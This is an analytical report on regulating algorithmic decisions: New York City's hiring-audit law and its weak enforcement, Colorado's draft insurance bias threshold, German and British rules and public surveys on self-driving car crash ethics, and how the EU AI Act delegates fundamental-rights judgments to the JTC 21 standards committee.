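Wright and colleagues tested what an ordinary applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about firms that recruit for low-paid work.

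The missing audits don't prove that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have done the audit but kept it private or posted it somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

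Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should. This happens because the definition of a covered tool depends on facts only the employer knows, such as whether a score outweighs every other criterion in its decisions. The city had turned fairness into a number that anyone could check, but it left employers to answer the vaguer question of whether they had to produce that number.

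Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but the published audits are probably not typical. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Its reason is unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool.

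Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense. A published ratio of 0.6 complies with city law but gives the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. A discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. The city set no pass mark, but the federal guideline acts as an unofficial one, and it probably affects which audits employers publish and which tools they choose.

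Applicants would have struggled to use the reports that employers did post. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, mostly tables with little explanation, and none gave applicants enough information to decide whether to avoid the tool. About a fifth of the ratios were missing because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

### One breach or seventeen

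DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and almost nobody complained. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached DCWP. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

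DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and nobody has established that each one broke the law. Still, the vague definition of a covered tool doesn't easily explain the gap, because all 32 companies had already published an audit. DCWP had mostly not used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

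The review took its 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore couldn't find the employers that had published nothing, the ones a regulator would most want to find. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that DCWP could act without a complaint but rarely did.

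DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaints system, check that audits are renewed each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints or to investigate all the potential breaches the Comptroller found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, expect employers to face closer scrutiny anyway.

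DCWP has since become more aggressive. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that by October Levine was promising to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff could fix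 the poor reviews, but to find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, DCWP will need investigations that don't start from a published audit.

### Colorado's draft threshold

Colorado's insurance regulator tried to go further and set a threshold. A 2021 state law, separate from Colorado's later general AI law, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the Division of Insurance circulated a draft rule that would have required life insurers to test their decisions for differences by race. Insurers don't usually know an applicant's race, so they would have estimated it from names and addresses, the kind of inference that New York forbids. The estimates would have misclassified some people, but they would have kept applicants of unknown race in the results, whereas New York's method leaves them out.

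The draft set its threshold as a difference instead of a ratio. An insurer would have had to investigate further if a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. A gap of 5% or more in the price of cover would also have required further tests to find out which outside data contributed to it.

Whether a difference or a ratio is more sensitive to a gap between groups depends on how many people succeed. When most people do, the difference is more sensitive. If an insurer approves 85% of white applicants and 79% of Black applicants, the six-point gap would exceed Colorado's threshold, but the impact ratio of 0.93 is well above four-fifths. The ratio is more sensitive when few people succeed. If a very selective employer passes 10% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the four-point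 gap would be within Colorado's threshold, but the ratio is only 0.60.

The threshold would have given insurers a clear trigger for action, which New York's law lacks. But the Division had not adopted it by October 2025. That month, it extended a different rule, on how insurers govern their use of data and models, from life insurance to car and health insurance. That rule requires insurers to document how they test for unfair discrimination but does not specify how large a gap is acceptable.

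## Self-driving cars in Germany and Britain: ethical principles and a human benchmark

New York's audit uses hiring software's results for thousands of applicants. Crashes in which a car can't avoid hitting someone are too rare to audit this way, so a government that cares what a self-driving car does to the people in its path has to write the rule before it has much data.

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time but can still choose which of three people to hit, and asked whether a court should punish him. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that Kohler was judging a split-second reaction after the event. With a self-driving car, engineers can decide how it will respond months in advance. Germany responded to this problem with principles about how a car may treat the people it endangers. Britain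 has concentrated on how well the car must drive overall, compared with a human driver.

### The German commission

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which first met in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. The 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, the president of the main motoring club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, many on ordinary matters such as liability, data and how a car hands control back to its driver. Rule 2 permits governments to license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

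Rules 7 and 9 cover unavoidable accidents. Human life comes before animals and property. The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or "offset" victims by sacrificing one person to save several. Those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

If a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a child or a pensioner, under rule 9 it can't choose between them by age. If a car is heading for three people and could swerve into one bystander, the ban on offsetting means it can't swerve just because one is fewer than three.

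The ban comes from German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked airliners, ruling that the state would be using innocent passengers merely as a means to save others. The commission followed this reasoning, though it acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute it.

The commission also thought a similar-looking policy, programming a car to keep the number of victims low, could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so the policy is in everyone's interest when the engineers write it, including that of the people it eventually kills. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The argument depends on reducing everyone's risk equally. A car that always steered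 towards the smaller group would not do this, because it would shift risk onto cyclists, who often ride alone.

This permission is hard to separate from the ban on offsetting, because a car's general programming determines what it does in a particular crash. The commission could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in imminent danger, and it recommended further study.

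The commission was also unclear about passengers. It described a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff or hit children playing ahead. It held that nobody may require passengers to give up their lives for others, but also that people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who don't. These two principles conflict in the cliff case.

### What the statute kept

In July 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can only choose between different harms, the system must consider the importance of what each would affect and give human life the highest priority. If the car must endanger one person or another, the system may apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

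This clause turns the ban on distinctions by age, sex and condition into a technical requirement, but it omits the ban on offsetting victims. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the clause doesn't prevent a developer from programming a car to hit one person instead of three, though the constitution might. The section also doesn't rank passengers against pedestrians.

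The clause also does not explain how to compare risks. This problem is more common, because a real car can rarely predict with certainty that someone will die. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10% chance of killing a cyclist, and another has a 3% chance of killing each of the car's four passengers. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so a car that minimises expected deaths would choose the first and endanger the cyclist. A car that minimises the highest risk to any one person would choose the second. Both choices comply with the clause because neither depends on who the cyclist is.

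The gaps are partly deliberate. According to the explanatory notes to the bill, published by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, any attempt to regulate individual dilemmas in advance would be incomplete, so a general framework for programming was more suitable. Kirchmair objects that carmakers have no right to make life-and-death decisions that the legislature has avoided. He mentions a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their owners' safety ahead of pedestrians'. In his view, the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights supports minimising harm, possibly even if that means weighing some lives against others.

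Kirchmair is right that the choice remains even if the law leaves it open, because the car will do something. But a detailed list of crash scenarios would probably miss most real crashes. The legislature could have said more about the general choice between minimising total harm and limiting the risk to any one person without having to foresee each crash.

The clause is also hard to check. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that its car meets the requirements. According to the notes to the bill, if the authority can't yet test a requirement, it will accept the declaration alone for a transitional period, so as not to slow the technology down.

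An inspector could easily clear a car that never estimates anyone's age. But a car should recognise children and slow down near them, because they are more likely to run into the road. A system that learned from human driving might also swerve harder for a child than for an adult, even if no engineer had programmed it to. To check for this, the inspector would have to run the same simulated crash many times, changing only the pedestrian.

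The clause has applied to few cars so far. The parliament's research service found in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that such cars had not reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026, although many cities were running trials and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year. Studies and companies mostly attributed this to the lack of internationally harmonised rules, which makes it hard to sell the same car abroad.

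### Forty million decisions

While Germany relied on a commission, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the public through a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. Visitors chose between two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing an elderly man or swerving and killing a girl. The scenarios varied nine things: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

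The American lung committee had asked people to rate values directly against each other. The Moral Machine instead asked people to choose between whole scenarios, and researchers inferred from those choices how much each feature mattered. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of a single feature, such as age, with everything else equal.

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger character than an older one. They also preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers and people of high status over people of low status, and had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and the fit over the unfit.

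These preferences varied by country, and the researchers grouped the countries into three broad clusters. The lead author, Edmond Awad, told MIT News that people everywhere shared the main preferences to some degree, but that the strength of those preferences differed. In an "eastern" cluster that included many Asian countries, the preference for the young was weaker. Awad and colleagues also found that the differences correlated with institutions and culture. People from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between people of high and low status.

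German law matches the respondents' preference for saving humans over animals, and it leaves open whether cars should save more lives over fewer. But it forbids cars from acting on the respondents' third strong preference, which is to spare children because of their age. Sophos News reported the researchers' comparison with rule 9 and warned policymakers to expect a backlash.

### Whether surveys should decide

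Self-driving cars endanger people who never agreed to ride in them, which is a good reason to ask the public what the cars should do. People may also reject cars whose choices they find repugnant. The fourteen appointees to Germany's ethics commission, two of them from carmakers, were not a cross-section of the population. Even a government that intends to overrule the public can use a survey to learn in advance which decisions it will have to defend.

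The Moral Machine is weak support for an actual rule, though. Its respondents were volunteers with internet access, not representative samples of their countries. In an interview with Inside Science, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked who the right people are to make such decisions. Awad told the same outlet that experts don't have to follow the public, especially when they find its preferences problematic. The scenarios also told people things a car wouldn't know, such as a pedestrian's social status and the certainty that she would die. If national preferences determined the programming, a car would have to value its passengers and pedestrians differently after crossing a border.

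In principle, too, a survey of majority preferences can't by itself justify lifting the German ban, because the ban protects the people whom a majority might rank last. Whether majorities should settle such questions at all is part of a wider argument about whose values should count.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Bigman and Gray questioned whether the public holds these preferences. The Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill and gave them no option to treat both people equally. In studies with a revised format, Bigman and Gray found that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally and ignore gender, age and status.

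Both results could be true. Suppose 49 of every 100 people always spare the younger character, while the other 51 think age is irrelevant and choose at random. They would spare the younger character in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5% of cases and the older one in 25.5%. The gap is 49 points, the same as in the experiment, although most of these people want equal treatment. Real respondents may not have split this way. Some may believe in equal treatment and still save the child when forced to choose. But the same average could result from a weak preference that nearly everyone holds or a strong one that half of them hold.

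The Moral Machine's researchers accept that the measurement method can affect the result. Bigman and Gray's format is closer to a legislature's real decision, because a statute can require equal treatment, as Germany's does. The conflict between German law and public opinion may therefore be much smaller than it first appeared. But equal treatment still doesn't determine whom the car should hit. The car could choose at random, stay on course or hit the fewest people, all without considering age.

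### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. As part of its work on the principles, the Department for Transport published *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, which reports deliberative research with members of the public. According to the report, British law already uses the "careful and competent" benchmark to judge people's driving.

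The benchmark is a careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it without driving as well as a careful person. But the benchmark is a legal standard with no matching statistic. A regulator can find out how many crashes human drivers have per million miles, but accident records don't separate careful drivers from the rest. Someone has to estimate how much safer than average a careful and competent driver is, and if the estimate is too low, a mediocre car could pass.

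The draft principles partly address this by describing behaviour that an examiner can observe without knowing a car's crash rate. The government's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, lists five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions.

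The transport department asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and published the draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026. Anyone could respond, with or without technical knowledge. The consultation on the ten proposed principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS. The final statement will guide the transport secretary's decisions on which vehicles to authorise, and the government may also use it to monitor them once they are authorised.

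Like the German clause, the benchmark has applied to almost no cars. An earlier law, from 2018, let the transport secretary list vehicles as automated, but the list was still empty in June 2026, as the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) note.

### Average safety and who bears the risk

Self-driving cars can meet a benchmark for overall safety while making some people less safe. Imagine a town where human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. If everyone drove carefully and competently, the total would be 80. Self-driving cars replace the human drivers, and the total falls to 70. The number injured in cars drops from 60 to 20, but the number injured on foot or on bicycles rises from 40 to 50.

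The cars beat the benchmark, but pedestrians and cyclists suffer a quarter more injuries than before. Most of the benefit goes to passengers, who chose to ride. The company has a commercial reason to prefer this result because passengers are its customers.

The German commission saw part of this problem when it insisted that programming to minimise victims must lower everyone's risk equally. But its rule 2 uses an overall comparison with human driving, as Britain does, and the statute omits the equal-risk condition. The British theme of interacting with other road users could lead examiners to look at how a car treats cyclists, but it doesn't limit how many cyclists the car injures. A regulator could set such a limit by applying the benchmark separately to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. The figures for small groups would take longer to become reliable, because serious injuries are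 rare.

### California's freeway ban

An average can also hide a failure that occurs in one kind of place. In November 2026 California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways for reasons unrelated to an overall crash rate.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions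 and restrictions.

Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. It said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt to freeway rides was the company's second there that year.

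The company's reply and the DMV's decision are compatible. Driving into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, but it endangers road workers, who depend on drivers to respect the closure. A crash rate averaged over all of a company's driving also doesn't measure how its cars perform in freeway work zones specifically. It also matters that three cars entered the same closure. When one person misreads a road sign, other drivers may still read it correctly, but a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake until someone fixes it.

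The ban could still lead to more injuries, because some passengers will presumably travel the same freeways with human drivers, who may crash more often there than Waymo's cars do. The DMV would need separate crash figures for freeways to judge this. Under Britain's draft principles, the construction incidents would probably count against the cars even if they crashed less often than human drivers, because a careful and competent driver obeys a road closure even when nobody is in the closed area.

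## The EU AI Act: fundamental rights handed to technical standards bodies

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers usually judge their own systems using instructions written by private standards bodies, whereas Britain's benchmark for self-driving cars leaves the decision to authorise them to a minister. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and covers all kinds of AI, from spam filters to border control. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. Legislators wrote these values into the Act as bans on a few uses, requirements for uses they considered high-risk, and a duty on some deployers to assess the effect on people's rights.

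### Bans on social scoring and "nudification"

Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers social scoring, which means using AI to rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

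If a city scored families on parking fines and overdue library books, and moved low scorers down the waiting list for nursery places, the ban would apply because neither has anything to do with nursery care. If the city scored families only on whether they had paid earlier nursery fees, the context would be related, and the city would have to show that losing a place is a proportionate response to a missed payment. Reasonable officials could disagree about that, so the ban includes an open-ended duty to act proportionately.

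A newer ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An amendment to the Act added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An inspector can easily recognise an app sold for undressing people in photographs. General image generators are harder to judge, because they have many legitimate uses and may produce such pictures only when their safeguards fail.

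### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, lending, marking exams, awarding benefits, policing and deciding asylum claims, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts. High-risk systems make up an estimated 10 to 15% of all AI, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

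The main duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Article 9 requires developers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

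Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. (Whether such oversight works in practice matters more for Colorado's law, which relies on human review.)

### The rights impact assessment

A developer can't foresee every setting in which customers will use its software, so Article 27 also gives some deployers a duty. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The same duty applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A supermarket that buys software to screen job applicants doesn't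 have to do an assessment, even though hiring software is high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

The deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those people could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

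It must then notify the public authority that supervises the market. A bank might list recent immigrants as a group its scoring software could wrongly refuse, and name the office that will hear their complaints. But the Act sets no level of wrongful refusals at which the bank must give up the software, and it doesn't oblige the bank to consult any immigrants. A guide that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights goes further. It recommends involving the people a system could affect and being open with the public about the assessment, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

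### How a voluntary standard becomes the working law

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the engineering detail to standards bodies. A law might require that toys not catch fire easily, for example, and a technical standard would describe the flammability test. The AI Act follows this model. Its technical detail comes from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

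The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, as it did for AI in 2023 and, in revised form, in 2025. The committee's experts write a draft, and national bodies collect comments and vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, any system built to the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers.

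Developers don't have to use the standard, but if they do, anyone who doubts that their system is lawful has to prove it isn't. Otherwise, developers have to show by other means that their system is lawful. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, conclude that companies can hardly stay competitive without following the standards. The developer of a face recognition system, for instance, may assess its own product if it applies the official standards, but otherwise has to pay an independent body to do it. Developers of hiring and credit software assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards, but a small firm with one lawyer will probably still prefer a published checklist to making its own case for what "sufficiently representative" means.

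The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In March 2024, it ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Both disputes concerned products. Gornet and Maxwell point out that until the AI Act, nobody had used these standards to certify respect for fundamental rights.

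### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires that remaining risk be acceptable, but it does not set an acceptable level or say who should judge it. The Commission's 2023 request asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, but Gornet and Maxwell found no express request for one on fundamental rights. The question of what risk is acceptable therefore went to JTC 21.

The committee's draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), came out for comment in May 2026. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and requires developers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The legislature passed that decision to the Commission, which passed it to the committee, which has left it to the company.

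Credit scoring software might wrongly reject 4% of creditworthy applicants born in the country and 7% of those born abroad. The risk is acceptable if the developer's criterion allows a gap of up to five percentage points between groups, but if it allows only two, the developer must reduce the risk. The draft doesn't rule out either limit. It requires developers to take account of the "state of the art", so a very lax criterion would be hard to defend. But it defines the state of the art as what people in the field generally accept as good practice, so a developer's limit depends partly on what its competitors accept.

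The draft includes an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance that a developer need not follow to conform to the standard.

The international risk management standard for medical devices also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable, so JTC 21's approach is not new. But a patient who accepts a device's risk usually also benefits from the treatment. When scoring software wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant is harmed, while the lender benefits from cheaper decisions. A company weighing that harm against its own savings has a financial interest in the result.

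Gornet and Maxwell object more fundamentally that no technical standard can certify respect for rights. A laboratory can establish whether a toy burns too fast, and the answer is the same across the EU. But whether a loan refusal violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, including the lender's reasons and alternatives, and only a court can decide. Gornet and Maxwell still think standards can help spread good practice, such as keeping proper records of tests.

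### Other choices about values

Acceptable risk is one of many such decisions. In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Michael Veale of University College London went through the Commission's 2021 proposal article by article and listed choices a standards body would face. Legislators later changed some of the wording, particularly on data, but the questions in the table remain.

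| Article | Requirement | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk | Identify risks to rights | Do harms to communities count, or only harms to individuals? Does stereotyping in search results count if nobody loses a job or a loan over it? |
| 10, data | State what the data are supposed to measure | How much evidence must a developer have that grades measure achievement, or that recorded crimes reflect actual crime? |
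| 12, records | Log what the system does | How much information may a developer collect about people in order to check that the system treats them well? |
| 14, oversight | Let people interpret the output | Should the screen show a red warning when the system is 80% confident? If two explanations are equally plausible, which should it show? |
| 15, accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level | Is any level too low to sell? Is a laboratory test enough, or must the developer run a trial in real conditions? |

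An example shows that some of these choices are less like routine engineering than they look. Police record more crime where they patrol more. A developer that treats recorded crime as actual crime will therefore build software that sends officers back to the same streets, even if the dataset is complete and free of typing errors. Veale calls bias the most visible of the choices and warns against treating it as the core of the problem.

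### The draft standard on bias

JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on bias, in the working group that Davenport convenes. It will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. The standard should at least settle the vocabulary and get developers who check their data to check their models too.

However, the standard's scope leaves companies with an important decision about which bias it covers. In February 2026, ETUC described the standard as covering bias that the developer or deployer does not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. DIN, the German standards body, words the scope slightly more broadly on its project page, saying that the standard "includes" bias that is unwanted according to those specifications.

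Suppose a developer specifies that its hiring software should prefer applicants without career breaks, and fewer mothers get interviews as a result. The developer could argue that the software works as specified and that the bias falls outside the standard. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer, but the software might already be certified.

The published scope also mentions no maximum level of bias. Measures of fairness can conflict, as they do in hiring, so a standard that only listed several would leave the developer to choose among them.

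The text was still a draft in late 2026. According to CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the committee circulated a working version in March for five weeks of comments, and ETUC proposed more guidance on reducing bias. DIN lists a new draft dated November 2026. National bodies must still vote on the standard and the Commission must review it before it can carry a presumption of conformity.

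### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they took part. Of the 143 it found, 78 (55%) represented companies or consultancies, with 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

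The committee's own survey, in spring 2025, had a different result. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 answered, and ETUC cautions in its newsletter that they may not be representative. Even if all 49 who didn't answer worked for industry, the other groups would still make up at least 38% of the committee.

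The two counts use different categories, and a freelance consultant could reasonably tick "independent" in a survey. The Observatory's sample also depends on who advertises committee work online. Neither count is conclusive, but the Commission had earlier told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

The number of seats probably matters less than the resources behind them. National delegations send experts to the committee, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft when a working group has no text to start from. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event, ETUC noted that it doesn't have 34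 experts to lobby 34 national bodies. ETUC has a formal right to give an opinion on drafts, but said this right has "limited teeth".

To widen participation, ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, started a group on inclusiveness within the committee in January 2023. Small Business Standards also leads the working group that drafted the risk management standard, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and ANEC €1.37 million. This money pays for some experts, but a large technology company can easily afford more.

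### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The organisation wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and publish the committee's minutes. The committee's code of conduct discourages participants from revealing who else took part.

The European Commission replied that it didn't have a list of affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, that the Court's ruling on access applies only after a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents earlier would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

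The Commission's distinction may be legally sound, but it gives the public the strongest right to see a standard only after the choices in it are final. Someone reading a draft during the enquiry can see that it sets no acceptable level of risk, but can't find out who argued for leaving one out. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the Ombudsman can't compel it to act.

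### Answering the moral question or avoiding it

Even a more open standards body would have to choose between making value judgments it has no authority to make and giving developers too little guidance. Suppose JTC 21 wrote into its standard that error rates may differ between groups by at most five percentage points. Developers would know what to aim for, and authorities could check compliance. But a private committee would have decided how much worse immigrants may fare than other applicants, and no voter could remove its members. If the committee left the number out, it would avoid claiming an authority it lacks, but developers would get no help with the hardest part of their task. Veale similarly argues that standards bodies make a value-laden decision if they set how confident a system should be in its output, and that if they leave the level to providers, they "are not really placing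 a standard on the market at all".

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law. A committee can meet both requirements when it specifies a screw thread, but not when it defines an acceptable risk to a fundamental right.

JTC 21 has so far mostly avoided the moral question. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Once the Official Journal cites a process standard, a developer that follows the process gains the presumption of conformity, whatever number the developer picked. An authority that considers a five-point gap too large would have to overcome that presumption without a number of its own to cite.

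The Commission defends the arrangement partly by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes engineers who know how the systems work, and that companies are the standards' main users. This is a good reason to let engineers design the test for a gap in error rates, but a weaker reason to let them decide how large the gap may be. Knowing how to measure a disadvantage doesn't qualify someone to decide how much of it other people should accept.

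JTC 21 has not been fast, although speed is another common argument for standards, because a committee can revise them without amending a statute. The EU took just over three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law, and the committee had not finished its standards on risk or bias after five years. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards ready by the end of 2026. That may have saved time, but it also left the drafting to fewer people.

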